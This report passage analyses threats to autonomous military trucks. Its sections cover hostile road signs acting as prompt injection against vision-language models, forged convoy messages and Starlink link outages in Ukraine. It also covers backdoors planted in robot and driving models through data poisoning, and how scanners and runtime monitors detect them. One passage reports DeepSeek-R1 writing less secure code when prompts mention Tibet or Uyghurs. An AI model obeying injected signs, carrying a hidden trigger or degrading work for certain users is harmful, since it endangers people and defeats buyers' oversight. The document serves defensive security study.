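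*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests with signs in real surroundings, where models chose among simple movements such as stopping, turning and going forward. The attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time across the models tested. At night, the success rate ranged from 55 to 97 percent. Distance and motion hindered the attack more than darkness did. A sign has to be larger to work from further away, and camera shake on uneven ground blurs the text, so the attack may work less well on a truck bouncing along a woodland track than on a slow indoor robot.

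Driving models are difficult to protect by filtering out written text because they must obey some signs. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), researchers edited photographs of real streets, then gave a model six camera views and an instruction to drive ahead. In one scene, the model mistook the text on an advertising billboard for a command and turned right. In another, it ignored a road closure sign and drove on. A filter that discarded all written text would have prevented the wrong turn, but it would also have removed the closure notice. The researchers' own defence, which judges whether a sign is relevant and whether the planned action is safe, handled both scenes correctly, but two scenes are too few to show how often it would fail.

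*Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of body-worn cameras, tested 12 models on 600 images. Some models were much more vulnerable than others, but the attacks worked best on tasks that called for a judgement or advice on what to do, including navigation and safety. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are well behind the newest ones. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studied teams of robots, but it added the hostile text directly to the robots' observations instead of having a camera read it, so it measures how the language model responds to a sign it has already read perfectly.

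All four papers concern general-purpose models. A truck whose software never reads text is immune to this attack. If the software does read text, the usual defence is to accept orders only through an authenticated channel and have ordinary code check each movement against the approved route. A hostile sign might still stop the truck or send it down the wrong fork within the permitted area, but not outside it.

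### Messages between trucks

Trucks can travel closer together if each one radios its speed and braking to the trucks behind, because the followers can brake before their own sensors detect any change. The danger is easy to calculate. Suppose two trucks travel 30 metres apart at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour, and brake equally hard. If they brake at the same moment, they stop 30 metres apart. Each second of delay before the follower brakes costs 15 metres, so a two-second delay uses up the whole gap. In general, the remaining gap is

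remaining gap = g − vτ,

where g is the starting gap, v the speed and τ the delay.

Trucks rarely brake equally hard. If the leader slows at 5 metres per second squared and a heavily loaded follower at 4, the follower needs about 5.6 metres more to stop. A delay of about 1.6 seconds, rather than 2, is then enough to use up the gap.

An attacker who only silences the radio may gain little. If the follower's radar detects the slowing truck half a second later, the column loses 7.5 metres and still stops safely. False messages can do more damage. A forged report of emergency braking could halt the whole column. If the leader is braking, a forged report that it is holding its speed could delay braking in a follower whose software prioritises radio messages over radar.

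The usual defence is for each truck to cryptographically sign and timestamp its messages, so that followers can reject forgeries and old recordings. Signatures don't help against jamming, however, or against an enemy who has captured a truck with working keys. Followers should therefore compare messages with their own radar and drop back when messages stop arriving. If trucks travel at 15 metres a second and send ten messages a second, a follower that reacts after missing three messages has already travelled 4.5 metres. Dropping back also keeps the convoy exposed for longer. Widening the gaps in a ten-truck column from 30 to 60 metres makes it 270 metres longer, so it takes another 18 seconds to pass any point where an enemy is waiting.

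Published tests of forged convoy messages are mostly computer simulations. They can show how one truck's braking error spreads down a column, but not how often an attacker could get a real truck to accept a forged message.

### The operator's link

A teleoperated vehicle has no driver if it loses its link, and even a short delay means the operator is steering by an out-of-date picture. A robot moving at 15 kilometres an hour travels about two metres during a half-second delay.

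Radio links are especially vulnerable on ground robots because their antennas are close to the ground, where trees, buildings and hills block the signal, and because an enemy jammer may be nearer than the operator. Fibre-optic cable can't be jammed from a distance, but vehicles and shellfire can cut it. Mediafax's *Starlink, „coloana vertebrală” a armatei ucrainene*, citing the BBC, reports that satellite links are less vulnerable to jamming than conventional radio and let operators work from further away. Ukrainian crews came to depend on Starlink for these reasons, and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026) credits it for much of the country's success with ground robots.

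The change replaced many local failures with fewer but much larger ones. In July 2025, a worldwide software fault cut Starlink along the entire front from 22:41 until about 01:05. One drone commander said several combat operations had to wait, according to Mediafax's *Pana globală Starlink a afectat comunicațiile militare ale Ucrainei*. Another outage along the whole front began by 07:28 on 15 September 2025, and service was gradually returning by 08:02, according to Lrytas' *Visame Ukrainos fronte užfiksuotas „Starlink“ veikimo sutrikimas* (2025). A robot with no backup link or software to drive itself would have stood still for those 34 minutes, in which it could otherwise have driven 8.5 kilometres at top speed.

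Russian forces lost access to Starlink in February 2026, when Ukraine and SpaceX, which runs the service, limited it in Ukraine to registered terminals. Ukrainian troops then retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, according to The Insider's *No connection* (2026). The timing suggests that the loss hurt Russian command and drone operations, but it doesn't show how much of the Ukrainian gain was due to the lost links and how much to the attack itself.

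### The Starlink restrictions of October 2026

The disruption that began on the night of 14 October 2026 was a speed limit, not a general outage. Without warning from SpaceX, Ukrainian terminals with accounts for Starshield, the military version of Starlink, lost their connection above a certain speed. These accounts had exempted Ukrainian users from earlier limits meant to stop Russian drones. The nominal limit was 160 kilometres an hour, but connections dropped at anywhere from about 72 to 161 kilometres an hour depending on the equipment and unit, according to Defence Ministry sources cited in Interfax-Ukraine's *Starlink restrictions complicate work of interceptors, Defense Ministry in contact with US*.

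Accounts of the next two days conflict. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) says the threshold fell to 60–80 kilometres an hour on 15 October before rising again. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) says it rose to 160 that day. The Defence Ministry declared normal speeds restored on 24 October, according to Сега's *Мъск пак ограничи Starshield за Украйна* (2026).

Báo Mới's *Máy bay không người lái Ukraine 'rụng như sung'* (2026) quotes a commander who said dozens of his aerial drones were heading for Russian targets when the video broke up. Many flew into the ground, at a cost of more than $1 million.

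The evidence on ground robots shows only that their operators faced restrictions. Two soldiers in the Donbas who pilot ground robots and small attack drones confirmed that the service had suddenly become restricted, according to Antena 3. tv3.lt's *„Tai prilygsta branduoliniam smūgiui“* says ground-robot operators ran into similar limits. Both articles appear to draw on the same Politico report, so they count as one source. Neither describes a lost ground robot or a failed delivery. Interfax-Ukraine's sources said the restrictions reduced the army's capacity for frontline logistics, but they didn't specify which vehicles.

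The speed limit should not have stopped the robots, because their usual top speed of 15 kilometres an hour is a quarter of the lowest threshold reported. It might still have affected them indirectly, for example if a relay drone above them lost its connection. The link may also have worsened at lower speeds, since the ministry reported later on 14 October that its quality below 160 kilometres an hour had improved, according to Babel's *Міноборони України*.

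October's record total of ground-robot missions makes a long, widespread stoppage unlikely, but it does not rule out a short one. The robots averaged about 1,000 missions a day, so a complete halt for one day would have cut the month's total by only about 3 percent. The monthly count had risen by about 6,000 since August, and growth on that scale could easily hide such a loss.

Ukrainian officials reported the same limit again in November. A SpaceX official denied it in *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin* (Altman, 2026), saying, "There has been no change." Later that month, two sources in Ukraine's military leadership said units were losing more drones and dropping some planned missions, according to *Перебої у роботі Starshield можуть ускладнити стримування наступу рф* (UA.News, 2026).

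Ukraine has partial substitutes. Dmytro Rohoziuk, whose army corps has used ground robots in large numbers, said it can switch to other systems, including mesh networks, in which each radio relays its neighbours' signals. But he said Starshield is not easy to replace, according to HeadTopics' *Starshield-Drosselung*. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment considers radio networks and mobile-phone links expensive, slow to respond and hard to expand, according to Báo Mới.

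### What the truck does when a signal fails

Designers have to decide in advance whether a vehicle that loses its link or its position will stop, continue, go back or hand control to a person. An enemy who learns which response to expect can plan for it.

On a highway, a truck without reliable information is usually safer stopped with its hazard lights on than driving. But in an ambush, a stopped truck is an easy target and may trap the vehicles behind it. An enemy who knows that a convoy stops whenever its link fails can choose where to stop it by jamming the link there.

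Continuing to move after losing the link can work for short interruptions. UNN's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine explained how restrictions on Starlink's operation* (2026) reports that in October 2026, Ukrainian drones flying at 110–120 kilometres an hour sometimes lost their connection for 10 to 20 seconds and kept moving. The air ahead of a drone is usually empty, but a truck travelling at 15 metres per second would cover 150 to 300 metres of road in that time. It could continue safely only if it could detect craters and people by itself. It would also need a reliable estimate of its position. An enemy who jams the link and spoofs satellite navigation signals at the same time could send the truck in the wrong direction without it detecting the error.

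A vehicle that loses its link behind a hill can often regain it by retracing its recorded track. But this brings the cargo back undelivered, so an enemy can cut off a position's supplies by jamming alone. The enemy can also predict the return route and mine it, and anyone watching could follow the vehicle to its depot.

A person can take over only if they can still reach the vehicle, which is doubtful if jamming caused the problem. They may also be busy with other trucks. If one supervisor looks after five trucks, all five need help at once and each takes three minutes, the last waits 12 minutes. In a leader-follower convoy, soldiers from the lead truck could drive the stranded vehicles, but this would expose the soldiers to the danger that driverless trucks were meant to spare them.

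A commander can reduce these risks by varying the lost-link rule along the route. On the 12-kilometre supply run described earlier, the truck might stop if it lost its link on the paved road, but continue to the next covered spot and wait if it lost it on the woodland track. This would make its behaviour harder for the enemy to predict. But the software would need to determine which stretch of road the truck was on, and a spoofed position could make it apply the wrong rule.

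## Can a model be made to misbehave only when a trigger appears?

An attacker plants a backdoor in a truck's AI model before delivery, by tampering with the model during training. The truck then drives normally until a particular trigger appears in its camera images or its orders. Jamming and spoofing, by contrast, require someone to interfere with a signal while the truck is on the road.

Call the clean model f and the tampered one g. Let x be an ordinary input, such as a camera image together with the truck's current instruction, and let x* be the same input with the trigger in it. The tampered model has a backdoor if

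g(x) ≈ f(x) for ordinary inputs, and g(x*) = a*,

where a* is an output the attacker chose, such as "brake". The clean model would respond to x* much as it does to x, because the trigger is usually something that should not affect the driving.

Ordinary training can teach a model to misbehave only when a trigger appears if an attacker adds poisoned examples that pair the trigger with the output they want. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce error on both the clean and poisoned examples, and a large model can usually fit both because the trigger distinguishes them. It learns the attacker's rule as another pattern in the data, like the rules for mud and tree trunks.

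### The two numbers that every study reports

Clean performance is the share of trials without the trigger in which the machine does its normal job. Attack success rate is the share of trials with the trigger in which the attacker gets the intended result. A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if both are high. If clean performance drops sharply, the buyer will reject the model. Ordinary acceptance tests measure only clean performance, because the testers don't know the trigger.

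Researchers count attack success differently. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counts a trial only if the robot carries out the attacker's whole sequence of movements, while *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts any failure of the original task. The second measure is easier to satisfy because robots sometimes fail without an attack. The clean model used in *FlowHijack* failed about 15 percent of the tasks in its hardest group, so it would have scored about 15 percent on those tasks without a backdoor.

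### Planted triggers and accidental ones

An accidental trigger is a condition missing from the training data that makes the model fail. A model trained on clear days may classify thick dust as a wall, and one trained only on intact roads may label a crater as flat tarmac. Nobody chose the condition or the result, and the failure often worsens gradually, so that thin dust reduces accuracy a little and thick dust reduces it a lot.

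A model can be made to misbehave mainly when a planted trigger appears. In one simulated test by An and colleagues, the trigger was an upside-down cup. The robot failed almost every time the cup was upside down, but only about 10 percent of the time when the same cup stood upright or lay on its side.

Results from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, allow a rough comparison between the accidental effect of an unfamiliar object and the effect of a backdoor trigger. They placed an extra object in front of four clean models in simulation, and the models failed their normal tasks in 6 to 32 percent of runs. That is about 3 to 9 percentage points more than in published results for the same models without the object, although the test procedures may have differed. When the same models had backdoors triggered by the object, they failed in 89 to 99 percent of runs.

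After a single crash, an investigator might not be able to tell a planted trigger from an accidental one, though the right repair depends on which it was. Training on more pictures of dusty roads should help a model that fails in dust, but if a planted trigger appears in none of those pictures, the training may weaken it without removing it. The distinction matters less to an enemy in the field, who can exploit an accidental weakness as soon as someone notices it.

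### Who could plant a backdoor

A malicious data supplier needs the least access, because it can poison a dataset without touching the model or the vehicle. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied an attacker who can change only a fixed number of training examples. For text models, the attacker might publish pages on the public web, which developers collect in bulk, or infiltrate a contractor that produces fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practicality of the second route less. For a truck, the equivalent would be a firm that films and labels roads. Such a firm may not know how its customer will filter the data or which model will be trained on it.

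A model publisher controls a model's weights and training but has to persuade others to use it. An and colleagues assume an attacker who takes an openly available robot model, tampers with it and releases it as an improved version. This attacker needs no access to the customer's network or vehicles. However, the customer will probably fine-tune the model, which can weaken the backdoor. In simulation, 10,000 steps of further training on clean data reduced attack success from 100 to 68 percent in one group of tasks and from 73 to 56 percent in another.

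The integrator, the company that adapts a model to a particular vehicle, is better placed to plant a backdoor. It has the weights, the fine-tuning data and the training software, and it knows where the cameras sit. It also trains the model last, so no one else's training can weaken the backdoor afterward. Huang and colleagues studied an attacker with this level of access, and their results suggest how much each part of it contributes. In one group of tasks, an attacker who could both tune the trigger to the model and control the training reached the target in 86 percent of runs. The rate was 69 percent with a tuned trigger but conventional training, and 20 percent with full control of training but an untuned trigger.

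In that test, access to the model mattered more than control over its training. A data supplier without access to the customer's model would be at a considerable disadvantage, unless the customer started from a published model that the supplier could also download.

An insider is an employee at any of these companies who can change the dataset, the training software or the finished weights. The company itself can be honest. How much one person could do depends on internal controls, such as whether a second person reviews changes to the data. The changes can be small. Huang and colleagues used two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones in their test on a real robot.

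In most cases, someone also has to put the trigger in front of the truck at the right time. The exception is a trigger that will turn up by itself, such as a place on the route or a word that soldiers use in their own orders.

### Tests on robot arms

The best evidence on backdoors in machines that move comes from robot arms. Li et al., An et al. and Huang et al. each attacked vision-language-action models (VLAs) on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm handles household objects according to written instructions. Its four groups of tasks range from simple pick-and-place jobs to longer sequences. All three teams also tried their attacks on real arms. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a model that interpreted street scenes but did not control a vehicle.

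| Study | Model and task | Setting | Poisoned share | Clean performance | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, moving objects | Simulation | 4% | 88%, 61% and 76% | 75%, 52% and 48% (attacker's task completed) |
| Li and colleagues | π0-fast, moving objects | Real arm | 4% | 60% | 50% (attacker's task completed) |
| An and colleagues | π0, moving objects | Simulation | 10% | 79–99% | 58–100% (normal task failed) |
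| Huang and colleagues | OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, moving objects | Simulation | 1% | 87% on average | 78% on average (attacker's task completed) |
| Huang and colleagues | π0.5, moving objects | Real arm | 1% | 60% | 57.5% (attacker's task completed) |
| Wang and colleagues | DriveVLM, answering questions about streets | Recorded images | 2.5–10% | Answer-quality scores mostly above the clean model's | 75–100% (attacker's answer given) |

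Li and colleagues tested a backdoor meant to make a robot arm carry out a different task from start to finish, rather than just freeze or fumble. The trigger combined an object in view with a word in the instruction. Success depended heavily on the task. With OpenVLA, the attack worked every time in the group of tasks that varied the objects, but only 19 percent of the time in the group with the longest tasks. For π0-fast, the paper gives an average success rate of 48 percent in one place and 43 percent in another.

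Averaged over the three models, a trigger word alone succeeded in 67 percent of trials, an object alone in 46 percent and the two together in 58 percent. For a truck, the object's lower success rate would favour the defender, because an outsider can leave an object by the road but would have trouble inserting a word into an order sent over an authenticated channel.

Backdoors that worked in simulation did not always work as well on a real arm. Li and colleagues also tested an older backdoor that forces the gripper open. With a visual trigger, it stopped the π0-fast robot in 94 percent of simulated trials but only 20 percent of real ones. Their own attack succeeded half the time on the real arm, about as often as with the same model in simulation. However, the real tasks were different and fewer, so the similar rates do not show that the attack works equally well on real robots.

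An and colleagues studied triggers that would look ordinary, such as the state of a cup or a common object in the background. Without the trigger, the altered model performed within about six percentage points of the original in every group of tasks. One version of the attack added only a slight error at the start of each movement, so the arm narrowly missed the object it was reaching for, which an observer could mistake for ordinary clumsiness. They describe the same kind of failure on a real arm in ten desk and kitchen tasks, but don't report how often the attack succeeded.

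Huang and colleagues reduced the poisoned share to 1 percent. At that level, their reproduction of the attack by Li and colleagues reached its target in only about 15 percent of simulated runs, while the method Huang and colleagues developed averaged 78 percent. Clean performance was 87 percent, compared with 91 percent in published results for the untouched models.

On the real arm, the attack completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 triggered trials. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be between 47 and 68 percent. The arm failed its normal task in 72 of the 80 trials (90 percent), but it often failed that task anyway. Without the trigger, the clean version succeeded in 62.5 percent of trials and the backdoored version in 60 percent, a difference of two trials out of 80. A buyer could not have used those scores to tell the two versions apart. Huang and colleagues did not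 test whether the attack works in new surroundings or with objects arranged differently.

Huang and colleagues also tracked simulated attacks stage by stage and found that even the weaker ones nearly always made the arm approach the trigger object. Those attacks failed later, while the arm was carrying the object or putting it down. It is therefore easier to make a robot abandon its task than to make it complete a different one.

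### A model that describes the road

Wang and colleagues attacked DriveVLM, a model that takes images from six cameras on a car and answers questions about what is happening and what the car should do. It is a vision-language model, not a VLA, because its output is text. Their trigger combined graffiti on a wall with a question in a language other than the usual English. When both were present, the model was supposed to give the attacker's chosen answer.

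The two versions tested had 235 million and 769 million weights. With 2.5 percent of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 75 percent of the time on both. At 5 percent, it succeeded 85 percent of the time on the smaller model and 95 percent on the larger, and at 10 percent it succeeded every time on both. Without the trigger, the models gave the attacker's answer at most 0.56 percent of the time. The attack success rates are all multiples of five, which would fit a test of only 20 triggered questions for each rate, so small differences between them mean little.

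The backdoor depended mostly on the question's language and would have been fairly unreliable for an attacker who could only paint graffiti. Graffiti alone succeeded in 30 percent of trials on the smaller model and 12 percent on the larger, averaged over the three poisoned shares, while the change of language alone succeeded in 85 and 95 percent.

Wang and colleagues report that the backdoor improved the model's ordinary answers. On the smaller model, five of the seven scores rose and two fell slightly. These scores compare the wording of an answer with a reference answer, so higher scores don't mean that a car would drive better. But a buyer who checked only answer quality would have no reason to suspect the tampered version.

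### How many poisoned examples are enough

Collecting more training data raises the number of examples an attacker has to poison if the attack requires a certain share of the data, but not if it requires a fixed number of examples. For example, an attacker who needs to poison 1 percent of a truck maker's driving clips has to poison 1,000 if the maker collects 100,000, and 10,000 if it collects a million.

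Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this on language models in 2025. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50.

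The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-weight model's training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker might control 0.1 percent, or about 155,000 documents of that length for the same model.

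Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, using a backdoor that made a chatbot answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, but the speed varied and the researchers could not explain why.

The figure of 250 may not apply to every model or attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the most advanced models have far more than 13 billion weights, and that producing gibberish is much simpler than, say, stealing data. An attack that requires a precise series of actions may need more examples.

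A truck maker also can't use the finding to work out how many poisoned driving clips would be dangerous. When Li and colleagues raised the poisoned share of OpenVLA's training data from 2 to 4 percent, average attack success rose from 61 to 75 percent. Raising the share to 10 percent made almost no further difference. But they did not vary the amount of clean data separately, so their results can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples mattered. Huang and colleagues' attack worked with two poisoned demonstrations per task, but each task had only 200 clean ones, and none of these studies tested two among 200,000.

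### A trigger that may have been nobody's plan

A model can also acquire a trigger that no one intended. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a possible case. The company gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model with openly available weights, and varied only an irrelevant detail about whom or what the code was for. With no such detail, 19 percent of the programs had serious security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent did.

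The company called this an increase of almost 50 percent, or about eight percentage points. Each combination of details produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure corresponds to 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations, so some differences of this kind will arise by chance, but it reports statistically significant effects for several politically sensitive subjects, including the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. Another language model graded the programs. In a check of 85 answers, it agreed with a human about whether the code was vulnerable 91 percent of the time.

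CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code for these customers. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training the model to treat certain subjects as objectionable may have unintentionally led it to associate their names with bad behaviour in general, and so to write worse code when they appeared. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike offered it as a possible explanation but did not test it.

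The small size of the effect is also evidence against a deliberate backdoor. Nearly three-quarters of the programs for the Tibetan customer had no serious flaw, so the supposed trigger would be a poor tool for a saboteur. Some of the bad code did not run, which is more likely to attract attention than to let an intruder in. Intent is still possible, because an attacker might accept a small effect that is easy to deny, but a difference in behaviour between two contexts is weak evidence of it.

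Programmers who use such a model to write a truck's ordinary code could introduce more security flaws because of an innocent detail in their prompts. A VLA could also learn unwanted associations with place names or groups of people mentioned in its orders, though CrowdStrike tested only programming.

### From a robot arm to an army truck

There is a strong case that a truck's model could contain a backdoor. Researchers have planted backdoors in models with different designs, and the effect depends on how models learn rather than on anything specific to robot arms. A model can also perform well and still have a backdoor. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulated tests, a backdoored model completed its normal task in 95 percent of runs and the attacker's task in 86 percent.

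The success rates are a poor guide to what would happen on a road. The real robot arms worked at tables with a few objects, whereas a truck's cameras shake, get dirty and see the same object from constantly changing distances. An and colleagues tested their inverted-cup trigger at half and twice its original size, and it still worked at least 95 percent of the time. If an object appears at its original size from ten metres away, those sizes correspond to distances of 20 and 5 metres, and a truck travelling at 15 metres a second gets from one to the other in one second. At 1 percent of the original size, attack success fell to 21 percent.

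A trigger also has many chances to work as a truck approaches it. Suppose it makes the model report a false obstacle in 10 percent of camera frames, and the truck takes 20 frames during the approach. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one false report would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If the software braked only after three false reports in a row, the chance of false braking would be below 2 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because consecutive frames look alike and their errors would tend to occur together. Still, the same backdoor could be serious in one truck and nearly harmless in another, depending on how many consecutive reports the software requires before braking.

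The design of the autonomy stack makes a larger difference. The arm studies apply most directly to trucks in which a VLA produces the steering commands, because a backdoor there could control the truck's movement directly. In a layered stack, a tampered perception model can only mislabel what the cameras see, so the attacker would have to find a wrong label that leads to the desired movement. The planner might drive into tall grass labelled as track, as in the earlier example, but LiDAR or a rule in the planning code might prevent a worse mistake.

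However, an attacker may want a truck to do something simpler than what these researchers wanted from a robot arm. Picking up the wrong cup and placing it on a plate takes a long series of correct movements, while a single unnecessary stop can block a road. On Huang and colleagues' real arm, the trigger prevented the normal task far more often than it produced the attacker's task. The simplest attacks on a convoy would be closer to the first result, so the lower figure of 57.5 percent understates the risk.

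An attacker would also have trouble testing a backdoor before using it. The researchers planted each backdoor themselves and tested it on the model they had changed. A hostile data supplier would have to guess how the customer's model turned out, and might wait years for a chance to use the trigger. Retraining in the meantime could weaken the backdoor without the supplier knowing. An integrator that still maintains the vehicle would not have this problem, because it could test each new version before releasing it.

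## Can a buyer find a hidden trigger, or limit the harm if not?

Repeated test drives find a driverless truck's common faults, but they are a poor way to find a backdoor, because an attacker can choose a trigger that almost never appears by chance.

### What 10,000 clean runs prove

Suppose a truck completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p per run, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

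(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. On the 12-kilometre supply run described earlier, these tests would cover 120,000 kilometres, and the truck could still fail as often as once in about 3,300 deliveries.

Now suppose a trigger is present in one run per million. The chance of meeting it at least once in 10,000 runs is

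1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1 percent. A 95 percent chance would take about three million runs, or 36 million kilometres. Even then the testers might see nothing, because a trigger doesn't work every time.

Both calculations assume that the tests resemble the missions. Ten thousand runs on the same three roads provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent runs. More importantly, an attacker can choose when and where the trigger appears. If the trigger is a symbol that appears on one test run in a million, a clean test record would show only how the vehicles behave without it. The attacker could put the symbol beside every road on the day of an attack, and the failure rate that day could be close to 100 percent.

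### Ways to inspect a model

An inspector can search for a trigger instead of waiting for one to appear. The method depends on what the supplier provides.

In trigger reconstruction, the inspector picks an output, such as "clear road", and runs a program that searches for the smallest change to camera images that makes the model wrongly give that output in many different scenes. A clean model usually requires a large change. If one small patch makes the model report "clear road" in nearly every scene, the patch is probably a trigger or something close to it.

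Text triggers are harder to search for than image triggers. A program can adjust a pixel's brightness little by little and check whether it is getting closer to the trigger, but there is nothing halfway between two words. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², possible five-token triggers. Triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, are harder still to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the backdoor did, managed to reconstruct such triggers for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

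A search can help even if it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a model whose trigger contained the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious, although none of them set off the backdoor. An inspector would have known to look for triggers related to deployment, but not what the model would do when triggered.

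In weight analysis, an inspector looks for statistical oddities in the model's stored numbers without running it. The inspector can also run the model and examine its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that some activation patterns separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But those patterns did not necessarily control the resulting behaviour, so switching them off might leave the backdoor working.

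Comparing the model with a trusted one narrows the search. If a supplier fine-tuned a published model and the buyer has the original, the inspector can subtract one set of weights from the other and study only the changes. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) applies the same idea to activations. But honest fine-tuning also changes the weights, and the comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

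A buyer can check the training data only if the supplier shares it. If 250 of a million driving clips are poisoned, a reviewer who watches 1,000 chosen at random has about a 22 percent chance of seeing at least one poisoned clip. The reviewer would then have to recognise it, and some attacks use examples that look normal and carry the correct label. Software can screen every clip for statistical outliers, but this works only if the poisoned clips stand out in some way.

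### What TrojAI found

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. It focused on finished models because buyers often have no access to the training data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran contests in which research teams' detectors had to pick out the tampered models from a batch the teams had never seen. The models' tasks ranged from classifying images to screening software for malware, and later contests included large language models.

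*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes trigger reconstruction as arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew, though it also needed the most computing power. Weight analysis was quicker and worked best on small models when the inspector had other models to compare them with. On large models, the traces of a backdoor could not be distinguished from the other weights. Detectors built for images often failed on language, which is discouraging for VLAs because they process both.

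TrojAI eventually ranked detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen tampered model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. When the evaluators tested existing detectors on small models that screen Android apps, the best scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one method of choosing the trigger.

The programme's most impressive figures come from a test that a buyer could not repeat, because it requires examples of the trigger, which a buyer doesn't have. Researchers took 40 language models with known backdoors and recorded their activations with and without the trigger. They averaged each group and used the difference between the averages to classify new inputs. The median score was 0.993, and in most cases the signal was clear by the fourth of the model's 32 layers. The mean was 0.998 for backdoors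 trained to respond immediately after the trigger and 0.865 for those trained to respond later in the text.

TrojAI also found that clean models develop weaknesses that look like backdoors, much like the accidental triggers discussed earlier. A detector may therefore flag a model that nobody tampered with. The warning is still worth acting on, but it is weak evidence that the supplier planted a backdoor.

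Reese and colleagues write that traditional methods of detecting triggers in large language models are obsolete and require too much computation to run, because the models have so many possible inputs and newer triggers are subtle.

### Microsoft's scanner

Less than two weeks after IARPA's report, Microsoft published a scanner that avoids much of this search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that a language model with a backdoor tends to memorise the poisoned examples that created the backdoor. When given only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, such a model often produces some of these examples, including the trigger.

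The scanner collects 510 outputs from a model in this way and picks out the strings that recur. It then adds each candidate string to the start of ordinary questions and checks whether the model pays unusual attention to the candidate and little to the rest of the prompt, whether its output becomes more predictable, and whether its answer differs sharply from the one it gives without the candidate. The scanner tests the ten best candidates in full and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

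The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models (88 percent) whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and none of the 13 clean models. With no false alarms among 13 models, the formula used for the truck trials gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 21 percent on the false-alarm rate. The scanner also flagged five of the six models that had learned to write insecure code after a trigger, a harder case because the output varies.

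Part of a trigger was often enough to set off a backdoor, which helped the scanner because it didn't have to recover the exact string. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. They had also created 45 of the 47 tampered models themselves, using just two kinds of backdoor, so the 88 percent is weak evidence of how well the scanner would do against an attacker who knows how it works.

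Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's weights and that the company had not yet explored its use on models that handle images as well as text. It is unclear how well the scanner would work on a VLA with a visual trigger, because an upside-down cup or a mark on a wall is not a string of text that the model could repeat.

### Catching a trigger while the machine is running

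A monitor that runs alongside the model only has to detect unusual internal behavior, so the buyer doesn't need to find the trigger in advance. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for robot models in *TrustVLA*. They found that visual triggers acted through a small, compact part of the image, and that covering this part returned a measure of the model's uncertainty to normal.

*TMT* (2026) describes a newer monitor and compares it with ten others, including TrustVLA. TMT uses runs without a trigger to learn how the numbers entering a robot model usually look and how they usually change from one layer to the next. It raises an alarm if either differs too much from the usual pattern. The researchers trained it on three simulated robot-arm tasks and tested it on other tasks, using three published attacks.

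| Attack | Trigger and effect | Attacks detected | False alarms | Average delay | Highest detection rate among the other monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | A white patch makes the task fail | 100% | 0.57% | None | 100%, with 0.57% false alarms |
| GoBA | An object redirects the arm to another goal | 83.4% | 8.6% | 0.3 model decisions | 42.9%, with 42.9% false alarms |
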